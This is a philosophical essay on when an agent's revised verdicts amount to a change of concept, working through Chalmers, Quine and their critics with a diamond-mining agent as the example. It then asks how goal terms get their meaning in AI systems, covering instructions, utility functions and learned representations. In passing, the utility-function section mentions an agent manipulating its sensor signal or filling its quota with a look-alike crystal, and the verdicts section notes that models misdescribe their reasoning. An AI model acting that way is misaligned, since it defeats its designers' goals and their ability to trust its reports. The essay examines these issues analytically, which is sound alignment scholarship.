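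Let S be "Every diamond is clear", and let E be "The north shaft contains dark stones with the samples' lattice." Suppose the substance agent's credence in E is 0.1, and its credence in S is 1 given that E is false and 0.05 given that E is true. Its overall credence in S is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905. When it finds the dark stones, its credence in S falls to 0.05. The agent was already disposed to make this large revision, so it changes its belief while keeping the same concept.

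The form agent would have said beforehand that such stones are not diamond. The test is clearest for a complete hypothesis W about the actual world, one that includes the dark stones and therefore entails E. Write cr₁ for the agent's credences before it learns E and cr₂ for those afterwards. If it conditionalizes, then

cr₂(S|W) = cr₁(S and W | E) / cr₁(W | E) = cr₁(S and W) / cr₁(W) = cr₁(S|W).

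The middle step holds because W entails E, so conditionalizing divides the numerator and the denominator by the same number, cr₁(E). Suppose the form agent starts with a credence of 0.1 in E, 0.02 in W and 0.95 in S given W:

| | S and W | W without S | W in total | S given W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning E | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| After conditionalizing on E | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
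| After dropping "clear" | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Learning E makes W ten times as probable, but S keeps the same share of W's probability. To get to 0.2, the agent has to move 0.15 of its credence from "S and W" to "W without S". E cannot justify the move, because E is true in both cases. If the agent is fully rational at both times, the content of S must have changed. Assuming that "clear" still means what it did, the agent has changed its concept of diamond.

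Chalmers uses the test against both of Quine's claims. If rational people could keep any statement come what may, without changing its meaning, then cr(S|E) would not be low for any S and E, which is obviously false. The claim that no statement is immune to revision is harder to dismiss. *Constructing the World, Chapter 7*, a handout on the argument, discusses Putnam's suggestion that the things we call cats might turn out to be robots controlled from Mars. Anyone who already had a low credence in "All cats are animals" conditional on that discovery could reject the sentence without changing its meaning. The sentence would then not have been a priori for them, at least in a sense that requires the possibility of certainty. Quine needs some such evidence for every sentence, and Chalmers doubts that there is any for a conditional of the form "If D, then S", where D describes a whole scenario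 including the total evidence.

### What the test takes for granted

The argument depends on the assumption that the agent never reasons badly. Someone who miscalculates may accept "36 + 27 = 73" at one time and reject it later without changing what any of the symbols mean. For a real agent, a fall from 0.95 to 0.2 therefore has at least two possible explanations, and the engineers cannot tell from the figures alone which is right.

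W must also entail everything the agent learns between the two times. Suppose the agent considers only the partial hypothesis H that there are dark stones with the samples' lattice. It thinks the colour comes either from a foreign mineral, in which case the stones are not diamond, or from small gaps in the lattice, in which case they are. Given H, it favours the foreign mineral by 19 to 1, so its credence that the stones are not diamond is 0.95. It then gets a microscope image that is 76 times as likely given gaps as given a foreign mineral. The odds become 1 to 4, and its credence falls to 0.2. The figures are the same as before, but this drop reflects only what the agent has learned about the stones, because H did not entail what the image showed.

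A complete W avoids this difficulty because it already includes the microscope image and any other evidence the agent could get if W is true. But only a very idealised thinker could consider a complete W. *Constructing the World* (Chalmers 2012) models this thinker on the vast intellect that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined. A real agent may have no credence in S given W, and then there is no 0.95 to compare with its later verdict. Even an ideal agent might have so many complete hypotheses that it gives each one a credence of zero. The ratio in the derivation would then be undefined, and the agent would need conditional credences that aren't defined as ratios.

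In practice, W needs to include only the evidence that the agent gets. This is an advantage of Chalmers' version with sentences of evidence over his version with whole scenarios. An engineer could write down what the agent would call a dark stone with the samples' lattice, then compare this with what the agent says after finding one. The engineer would still have to rule out other causes of a difference, such as retraining that altered the agent's verdicts without giving it any evidence.

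The other words must keep their meanings too. If the agent narrowed "clear" to mean "flawless", its credence in "Every diamond is clear" could fall from 0.95 to 0.2 while the meaning of "diamond" stayed the same. The words that describe W could also change meaning. Chalmers concedes that Carnap's method takes the meaning of this basic vocabulary for granted. He connects this with Quine's later argument that a speaker's dispositions are always compatible with several ways of assigning reference to their words. The version that uses evidence may reduce the problem because it needs fewer words, but those words must still keep their meanings.

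### Can a rational agent change its verdict?

Suppose the engineers ask the form agent to keep a second word, "olddiamond", for whatever it used to mean by "diamond". If it says the dark stones are diamond but not olddiamond, it has plainly changed what it means by "diamond". But it might say they are both, and that it was wrong to think otherwise. Chalmers then has to either find a mistake in the agent's reasoning, before or after the discovery, or deny that "olddiamond" has the old meaning. His critics think there may be neither a mistake nor a change of meaning.

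In *Quinean Updates*, Bryan Pickel and Moritz Schulz defend Quine by arguing that his two claims, properly understood, are largely consistent with Bayesianism. They could be consistent because conditionalization limits how an agent updates its credences but puts few limits on the credences it starts with. Suppose one reasonable agent starts with a credence of 0.95 in S given E and another with 0.05. If both learn E and conditionalize, the first keeps S and the second gives it up. If Quine's point was about the range of reasonable responses to evidence, this example supports it. Chalmers could answer that the two agents probably had different primary intensions for "diamond" all along, and that the example doesn't affect his test for a single agent.

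A critic who wants a single agent to go from 0.95 to 0.2 has to let it revise its conditional judgements. Perhaps the form agent at first thinks that colour and structure are equally good ways to sort crystals. Then it works with the dark stones for a month, finds that they cut and wear like the clear ones, and decides that structure is the better guide. Chalmers would put the month's findings into W. An ideal agent that merely supposed W would have taken account of how the stones cut and wear, so it should have given the later verdict from the start.

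This reply assumes that only one verdict is rational given W. If either classification of the dark stones is reasonable, the agent could choose one when it supposes W and the other when it comes to believe W, as Dowell argued that people sometimes do. The agent would then violate conditionalization, but it would not obviously be irrational. The best-known argument for conditionalization is that an agent that violates it will accept a series of bets on which it is certain to lose. But whoever offers the bets has to know in advance how the agent will depart from the rule, and here nobody knows that, including the agent. The handout lists rational revision "by resetting priors" among the objections to the test, and this objection seems hard to answer without a stronger account of rationality than Bayesians usually offer.

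In *Scrutability and Epistemic Updating*, Schroeter (2014) questions the stronger forms of scrutability, including Chalmers' claim that conditionals such as "if D2, then diamond is Z" are a priori. She objects that these forms depend on controversial norms for answering questions like "what is x?", and that semantic externalists have good reason to reject these norms. An externalist might say that the agent's answer to "what is diamond?" should be judged by the stones themselves and by how people have used the word. The agent's verdict before it saw a dark stone would then be a first attempt at an answer, with no special authority over later ones.

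Schroeter explains coordination between speakers by their shared history with a word rather than by matching conditions, and one could say the same of a single agent at two times. If the agent treats its verdicts before and after the discovery as answers to the same question about the stuff on the bench, it can keep the same concept even though the verdicts differ.

It is hard to say when the concept would change. An agent might drop "clear", then "hard", then "crystal", sincerely regarding each step as a correction, and end up applying "diamond" to sand. An externalist could rule out the sand by requiring some link to the original samples. But the samples are also clear stones and things from this region, and the link has to be to them as pieces of C. The form agent's word was originally for the clear ones, so the externalist needs some reason to think that it referred to C as a whole from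 the start.

Chalmers (2014) replied to Schroeter and two other critics in *Front Loading and Fregean Sense*. Frontloading, his usual method of putting empirical information into the description, also works for the history of the word and the community's use of it, so an ideal agent would take them into account when it considers W. He can also let Schroeter keep her notion of concept and use his own for other purposes, since he claims only that a change in the primary intension is a conceptual change "of the relevant sort". But if an agent can change its primary intension and keep the concept it shares with everyone else, it is harder to argue that understanding the word requires keeping the role.

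### Deference to other speakers

Many people give up part of a role because somebody tells them to. In an example by Tyler Burge, a man whom Ball calls Bert thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis is a disease of the joints, and Bert says he made a silly mistake. Burge argues that Bert had the doctor's concept of arthritis all along. Otherwise they would not have disagreed, and Bert would have had no mistake to admit.

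Chalmers accepts that Bert made a mistake, and attributes it to Bert's deferential use of "arthritis", which is much like Le Verrier's wife's use of "Neptune". Bert was already disposed to change his verdict if a doctor corrected him, so his primary intension stayed the same. In the mine example, suppose the form agent would have given "Every diamond is clear" a credence of only 0.05 conditional on the engineers calling the dark stones "diamond". If they do, the agent drops "clear". If they later tell it that some diamond is soft, it may drop "hard" too. By Chalmers' test the agent has kept its concept, because it conditionalized each time. But it no longer identifies diamond by how the crystals look or feel, and the only part of the role that remains is its habit of asking the engineers.

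Ball argues that a rational person could defer like this about everything. Most people would let a mathematician correct them about whether 1 is a prime number. If enough competent speakers said that "is identical to" applies only to medium-sized objects, somebody might even believe them and give up "Hesperus is Hesperus" as a result. Ball calls someone a Quinean thinker if, for every belief she has, some evidence would lead her to give it up. No sentence is a priori for such a person in Chalmers' sense, but she could still find "Hesperus is Hesperus" obvious and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" surprising. So the difference between the two sentences can't be that the first is a priori, although this is how Chalmers explains it.

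Ball doubts that a priori truths explain how people reason, even if most people are not Quinean thinkers. He compares the explanation to saying that a rock fell because it was igneous, which makes no difference, since other rocks fall too. He also cites psychological research on how readily people accept testimony, including work by Jaswal and colleagues in which young children trusted what they were told over their own experience. This research is suggestive, but children who believe a false report are not ideal reasoners, and Ball does not claim it is decisive.

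Ball considers several replies on Chalmers' behalf:

- Deferring about everything might be irrational. Ball answers that Chalmers' own account of Bert treats deference as rational, and it is hard to see why it should stop being so when Bert defers about other words.
- People might have a second, non-deferential version of each concept and use it for their reasoning. Ball finds no sign of this when he reflects on his own thinking, and adds that a Quinean thinker could lack the second set.
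- Chalmers could ignore worlds in which the thinker is wrong about how others use words. This would make Bert's claim that arthritis can occur in the thigh come out as a priori in the new sense, although on the doctor's usage it is false.

(The doctor needs correcting too. Ball points out that rheumatoid arthritis can spread beyond the joints.)

Some of these cases do not depend on testimony. Ball describes believing that Barry Smith is an ontologist in Buffalo and that Barry Smith is a philosopher of mind in London. He was prepared to infer that some ontologist works in London, until he realised that one person was unlikely to have had both careers and concluded that there were two Barry Smiths. The inference had looked as safe as any in logic, but he gave it up because of what he knew about human careers.

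Chalmers can also reply that primary intensions could help detect a change of concept even if they do not explain why some thoughts are trivial. Ball grants, at least for the sake of argument, that a Quinean thinker has primary intensions. One could therefore still compare her conditional credences at two times and ask whether she was disposed to change her verdict. The comparison does not require any sentence to be a priori for her, but the words that describe the evidence must keep their meanings. Ball's argument seems weaker against this use of primary intensions than against the claim that they explain triviality.

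### What the agent may give up

Suppose the north shaft holds 5 units of clear C and 40 units of dark C, and the form agent's goal is to bring up as much diamond as it can. Before it revises the role, it counts 5 units, and afterwards it counts 45. If the agent is fully rational and does not defer to anyone, on Chalmers' account it has changed its concept. The shaft holds 5 units by the goal it started with, and the other 40 count only under the new one. Schroeter's view allows us to say instead that the shaft held 45 units of diamond from the beginning and the agent was wrong to leave out the dark ones.

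If these critics are right, a competent user may abandon the role without changing the term's meaning. Suppose engineers wanted diamonds for lenses and the agent delivered dark ones. They could not accuse it of misunderstanding "diamond", since they should have asked for clear diamond. Engineers who wanted the stones for drill bits might be pleased with the delivery, even if Chalmers is right and the agent changed its concept in order to make that delivery.

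Chalmers' account would help the engineers who make lenses only if the agent had a settled verdict about dark stones before it found any, and did not use "diamond" deferentially. If it did defer, and people at the mine called the dark stones "diamond", then its use of the word required it to drop "clear". An agent that instead insisted on clear stones after the engineers had corrected it would have reasoned badly or changed its concept.

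## What could fix the meaning of a goal term in an artificial system

Whether an agent has a settled verdict about dark stones, or leaves the matter to the engineers, depends on how they built it. At least three different things could serve as its goal term:

- a word in an instruction, such as "Bring up as much diamond as you can", typed to a language model (a network trained to predict text);
- a variable in an explicit utility function, which is a formula that gives each state of the world a number for how good it is;
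- a representation that the system formed during training, such as a pattern of activity that steers what it collects.

Each of these could have a primary intension, a place in a shared convention, or a causal link to C, but they would get them in different ways.

### A word in an instruction

When the engineers use the word "diamond", it has its ordinary English meaning, so their instruction has a meaning even if the system understands nothing. It is less clear whether the word means anything when the system uses it, for example when it writes that diamond is most likely to be found in the north shaft.

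Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) think a language model's words may well refer (*Do Language Models' Words Refer?*). A model takes in only text, but that text has a history that links it to things in the world. In their example, Luke reads an article consisting of one false sentence, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats it. He refers to Peano although everything he has heard about Peano is wrong. A system that picked up "diamond" from other people's sentences may be in much the same position. If so, it needs a causal link to C, but no descriptive role, for the word to refer to C.

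In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) objects that Kripke's chains require more than causal contact, because each speaker must intend to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) likewise argues that without this intention, a word gets either a new referent or none. Mandelkern and Linzen are cautiously optimistic that a model could have such intentions, but they treat the question as open.

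The other objection is that a word's history doesn't single out one referent. H2O is in the history of "water" and XYZ isn't, which explains why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ. But oxygen is in the history too, since every sample of H2O contains it. Likewise, every labelled sample of C contained carbon, and an agent whose word "diamond" meant carbon could fill its quota with graphite. Speakers may defer to chemists, who don't call pure oxygen "water", but Ostertag replies that they would have to defer to just the right class of the chemists' uses, which takes more than a bare history. Chemists' use of the word also varies with their purpose. A chemist who asks for more water for a warm bath will accept ordinary water, but the same request means something stricter in an isotope-sensitive study.

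The role "clear, hard crystal" would solve the problem, because it fits C and not carbon in general. But Stalnaker can say that the engineers' interest in clear, hard crystals is one of the facts that made the word refer to C, so this solution doesn't vindicate Chalmers and Jackson. It still suggests that somebody, though perhaps not the system, has to have a role in mind. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly grants that inherited histories connect a model's words to earlier human uses, but finds that they leave reference underdescribed.

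Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five positions. The first is that language models have syntax but no semantics. The second is that they grasp how words relate to other words but don't refer to anything. The third is that they refer because their internal map of concepts resembles the world, and the fourth is that they refer because they belong to a chain of communication. The fifth is that they refer only once people have trained them with feedback on their answers. Søgaard argues against the fifth by imagining feedback training that leaves a model unchanged because it was already optimal. The trained model's words would then refer, while those of an identical copy without the training would not. He finds this absurd, but an externalist might accept it, since Putnam's Earthling and his twin also differed only in their surroundings.

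Søgaard combines internal and external causes. He thinks an internal map naturally fixes concepts such as colours, while chains of communication are better suited to proper names. "Diamond" could depend on both. The system's map might supply verdicts about described crystals, and so something like a primary intension, while a chain of communication linked the word to C. Jackson's convention is harder for a system to join, because its members have to know what is associated with the word, and a system could match people's usage without being party to any agreement.

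### A variable in a utility function

A programmer can rename the variable "diamond" to "X17" without affecting what the program does, so the variable's content can't come from its name. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe a short program that tries to divide 5009 by every smaller integer above 1, finds no divisor and prints that 5009 is prime. They explain the meaning of the output by what the program computes. A variable that counted the clear, hard objects in a model of the mine could get its meaning in the same way, although that meaning would also depend on how the model's states correspond to the mine.

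Such a variable has no value for states that aren't in the model. If the agent changes its model, the designers need a rule for carrying the utility function across, and de Blanc proposed one in 2011. He first considered avoiding the problem by defining utility over the agent's sensor readings, because the possible readings stay the same when the model changes. He rejected this because designers care about the surroundings, and an agent can manipulate a signal that merely stands for them. His own procedure has five steps:

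1. Describe the old model, O₀, and the new one, O₁, as finite sets of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Both models have the same actions and readings.
2. Look for a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and another map, written φ⁻¹, in the other direction. The second need not be a true inverse of the first.
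3. Test how well each model can simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in O₁, translate the state into O₀, apply the action there and translate back. Then compare the result with O₁'s own prediction, do the same in reverse, and compare the predicted sensor readings.
4. Measure each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which is zero when the distributions P and Q agree and grows when Q gives a low probability to something that is likely according to P. Choose the maps that make this sum as small as possible:

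   Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities.

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, so that the matrices don't fit together. The version above follows the paper's verbal description.)

De Blanc tested the procedure on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four locations. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five locations. He ran a search from ten random starting points and found several different solutions. In the best one, each new end maps to the corresponding old end, the second location to the old second, and the fourth to the old third, while the middle location is split almost evenly between the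 old second and third. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other location gets 0, as one would hope. If the goal had been to stand one step short of the right end, the same map would give the fourth location a utility of 1 and the middle location about 0.5.

The procedure preserves a position in a pattern of actions and readings. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. This resembles Jackson and Pettit's definition of "right", except that no speakers share the pattern by convention. It isn't a primary intension, because the best-fitting map needn't match what an ideal reasoner would conclude on accepting the new model. It also isn't one of Stalnaker's propositional concepts, because the procedure doesn't determine what the old formula would have meant in other circumstances. Soames could regard it as a way to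 choose a new goal when the old one no longer applies.

In the diamond case, the procedure follows the role further than most engineers would want. Suppose the old model has one state for holding a diamond and one for holding nothing, and the new model has separate states for holding C and holding Z. If the two crystals look alike and respond alike to every action, nothing in the formula favours C over Z. A map that sends both states to the old diamond state matches every sensor reading and gives both a utility of 1. The agent would then score 30 for flooding the region with Z, as it would under the description.

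This happens because the translated function's output depends only on the state it is evaluating. Whether a rigid term applies also depends on what the samples actually are, and the function has no separate input for that. To get the behaviour of a rigid term, the designers would have to start with a model whose states already recorded whether a crystal was the same stuff as the samples.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. He left open what to do when the agent's sensors change, when the two models divide time differently, and when states are continuous. He also suggested giving utilities for only some states of a single model and having the agent generalise to the rest. Engineers who train a network on labelled crystals do something similar, except that they can't see which states the network has.

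### A representation learned in training

Nobody chose the learned representation as a word, so theories of mental content may seem more suitable than theories of language. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) notes that people find it natural to apply such theories to language models, and asks whether they are the right ones. Cappelen and Dever instead start from the philosophy of language. In their main example, a network called SmartCredit rates a mortgage applicant, Lucie, as high risk. Her bank can show her every connection in the network, but the connections don't explain why the output is about risk. They compare looking for meaning in the connections to examining a dollar bill's molecules to find out why it is valuable. Both the output's meaning and the bill's value depend on how people use them.

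Kripke's theory doesn't apply directly, because SmartCredit never points at anything or intends to use a word as others do. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for a more abstract pattern that both people and machines could fit. They propose that training anchors a network's outputs to a property, much as a naming ceremony anchors a name to its bearer. The programmers label old cases as high or low risk, score the network by how well it matches the labels, and adjust its connections to improve the score. This anchors its outputs to the property of being high risk. By the same reasoning, scoring a network against labelled crystals would anchor its output to diamond, whatever features it uses to recognise diamonds.

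Several choices remain in defining the anchor. If the engineers mislabelled three pieces of quartz as diamond, the anchor could be the property they meant to mark, or a gerrymandered one that covers diamond and those three pieces. The scoring rule may matter too. Suppose a case really is high risk and the network lowers the probability it assigns to high risk from 0.01 to 0.001. The Brier score, which is based on squared errors, raises the penalty by less than 2 per cent, but the logarithmic score raises it by 50 per cent. The two rules therefore train different habits, and either could define the anchor.

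Cappelen and Dever would settle such choices by asking which interpretation gives the interpreters the most knowledge, adapting Timothy Williamson's proposal to maximise the knowledge of the one being interpreted. Their test makes sense for a detector, whose outputs people read to learn something, but it seems less suitable for a goal. In their example, the meaning of SmartCredit's output could depend on whether the bank has a policy against lending to bitcoin speculators, so a change of policy could change the content while the network stayed the same. Engineers who want to predict what an agent will collect need a content that doesn't depend on their own plans in this way. Cappelen and Dever also say that inner states that never appear as outputs are a harder problem, which they leave for later.

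Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to be able to log a system's goals and beliefs as it runs. Finding that a concept is active isn't enough, because a system that represents a war may believe that one has started or have war as a goal. To avoid arguing about whether machines have minds, he allows for goals in a thin sense, in which a thermostat can aim at 70 degrees.

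He says that most theories of mental content rely on two principles. On the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be those of training. On the use principle, it represents what it directs later processing and behaviour towards. Researchers found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. The two principles roughly agree here, though other bridges could also activate the feature. In v1, however, the agent's inner state for diamond would correlate with C, with clear, hard crystals and with the engineers' label, and would direct the agent towards all three. Neither principle determines which of the three the state represents until the engineers find or invent a case in which the three differ.

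Goals are also harder to decode than beliefs. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained a classifier to tell from the network's activity whether a given square held a black tile. They could do this because they knew where the tiles were. Chalmers points out that it isn't obvious how to extend the method to goals without independent information about what the goals are.

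Under externalism, a system's internal states alone don't show whether its word refers to H2O or XYZ. Chalmers suggests giving interpreters facts about the environment, or limiting them to narrow content, which depends only on the system's internal states. As a compromise, they could log a description, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water", usually without much loss. That seems right for most beliefs, but the loss could be large for a goal. An interpreter who logged "the clear, hard crystal common here" would wrongly predict that an agent with a rigid goal term will flood the region with Z. The log would also have to record which of the two matrices the term has.

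In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever doubt that one abstract theory will cover both people and machines. They argue that the facts that give words their meaning are contingent. A name's meaning depends on its causal history partly because speakers treat that history as relevant, and they could have ignored it. An AI system may lack communicative intentions and be unable to take part in conventions of trust and truthfulness, so something else may fix its meanings. For the early language model GPT-3, they suggest that this might include how the Common Crawl archive, a large source of its training text, selected and stored web pages.

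But not everything can fix a meaning. If Alex claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing because of where its quartz crystals are, he has to explain how crystals could do that. Cappelen and Dever would ask what we use contents for, such as assessing actions, and whether the alien facts could serve similar purposes. That standard is permissive, but a learned goal state would probably meet it more easily than the rock would, because the goal state helps to explain what the agent does.

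The same paper distinguishes two kinds of deference. Suppose people want a word, "gloobish", for a category that only an AI system has found. In semantic deference, the word means "has the feature the system picks out when its red light flashes". In metasemantic deference, the word simply means that feature, because of how people got it from the system. The distinction also applies to an agent that gets "diamond" from its engineers. Relabelling the sand could change what the agent's word applies to if the deference is semantic, but not if it is metasemantic.

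This comes close to the dispute between Chalmers and Stalnaker, but neither Cappelen and Dever nor Chalmers applies the contrast between epistemic and metasemantic two-dimensionalism to an AI system's goals. Cappelen and Dever briefly discuss alignment, pointing out that a rule forbidding a system to injure people presupposes that the system shares our concept of injury. If it doesn't, they suggest looking for one of the system's own concepts whose content depends on facts about human flourishing. The designers could recognise such a concept only if they already knew a good deal about what gives the system's concepts their content.

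### Verdicts and retraining

The most direct evidence of a stable role would be the system's verdicts on described cases. The engineers could ask whether a dark stone with the samples' lattice is diamond, and then vary the wording, the language and the order of the questions. Chalmers thinks that if a system gives the same wrong answer each time, it probably has a false belief, and that if its answer depends on the prompt, it lacks a stable belief. The engineers could apply the same test to roles. Chalmers also cites experiments in which researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but didn't mention it when asked what tower Rome has. A verdict on a described case may likewise fail to carry over to other tasks, so the engineers should also put real stones in front of the agent and see which it collects. The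 system's explanations are weaker evidence, since models often misdescribe the reasons for their answers.

A role should also survive training on other matters. If the agent learns to drive a new lift and then calls quartz "diamond", its grasp of the role was never very firm. A changed verdict is harder to interpret when the training does concern diamond. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories after training until it often disagrees with its original labels. It may have become better than its makers at finding cancer, switched to a medically sounder category, or drifted to one of no interest. They ask whether its outputs are still about cancer in each case, and concede that simply applying Kripke's theory won't answer this.

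Changing how a system is scored might also change what its output means. In another of Cappelen and Dever's examples, a programmer trains a system to predict which loans people will default on, then switches to scoring it by how much money its mistakes cost. Its predictions of default get worse, but bank profits rise. If its output now means "costly default", it isn't making more mistakes. The programmer next scores it by the overall health of the bank. This doesn't settle whether the system now looks for loans that improve the bank's health. A human adviser who said he looked for such loans would seem to be hiding his method, because that overall aim explains why he looks for certain features but isn't one of them. Similarly, engineers who reward an agent for the price of its stones can't infer from this that its inner goal state represents price.

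The conditional-credence test does not reliably distinguish learning from a change of meaning in a network trained by gradient descent, the usual method. The test assumes a rational agent, which updates by conditionalization and so keeps its credence in S given W when it learns E. Gradient descent instead measures the network's error on some examples and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Many outputs depend on the same weights, so training on one sentence can alter answers about another, whether or not the first is evidence about the second.

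A toy system with three weights, w, u and v, shows how. Let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose that the system's credence in E, that the north shaft contains dark stones with the samples' lattice, is σ(w + u). Its credence in S, that every diamond is clear, given the complete hypothesis W, is σ(v − w). It starts with w = 0, u = −2.20 and v = 2.94, which gives 0.1 and 0.95. The engineers now train it to accept E, using the logarithmic score and a step size of 1. Each step adds 1 − σ(w + u) to both w and u:

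| Training steps | Credence in E | Credence in S given W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

A conditionalizing agent would have stayed at 0.95 in the last column, because W already includes E. The toy system falls to 0.76 only because its two credences share the weight w. If its credence in S given W had been σ(v), with v a separate weight, training on E would not have changed it. Gradient descent can therefore pass the test, but nothing in the method ensures that it will, and the outcome may depend on the size and number of the steps. A system that reads about the stones in its prompt keeps its weights fixed, so it avoids this problem, though it may still reason badly about what it reads.

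A fall from 0.95 to 0.76 after retraining is therefore poor evidence that the system has a new concept. Under Chalmers' test, such a change counts as a change in content only if the agent is fully rational, and this agent isn't. The engineers could get somewhat better evidence by retraining one copy of the agent on reports about dark stones and a control copy on the same amount of text about lifts, then asking both about the same described crystals. If both copies' verdicts shifted by the same amount, the change would have had little to do with diamond. If only the first copy's verdicts shifted, the reports would be responsible, but the engineers would still have to find out whether that copy had drawn a conclusion from them or had come to sort stones differently.
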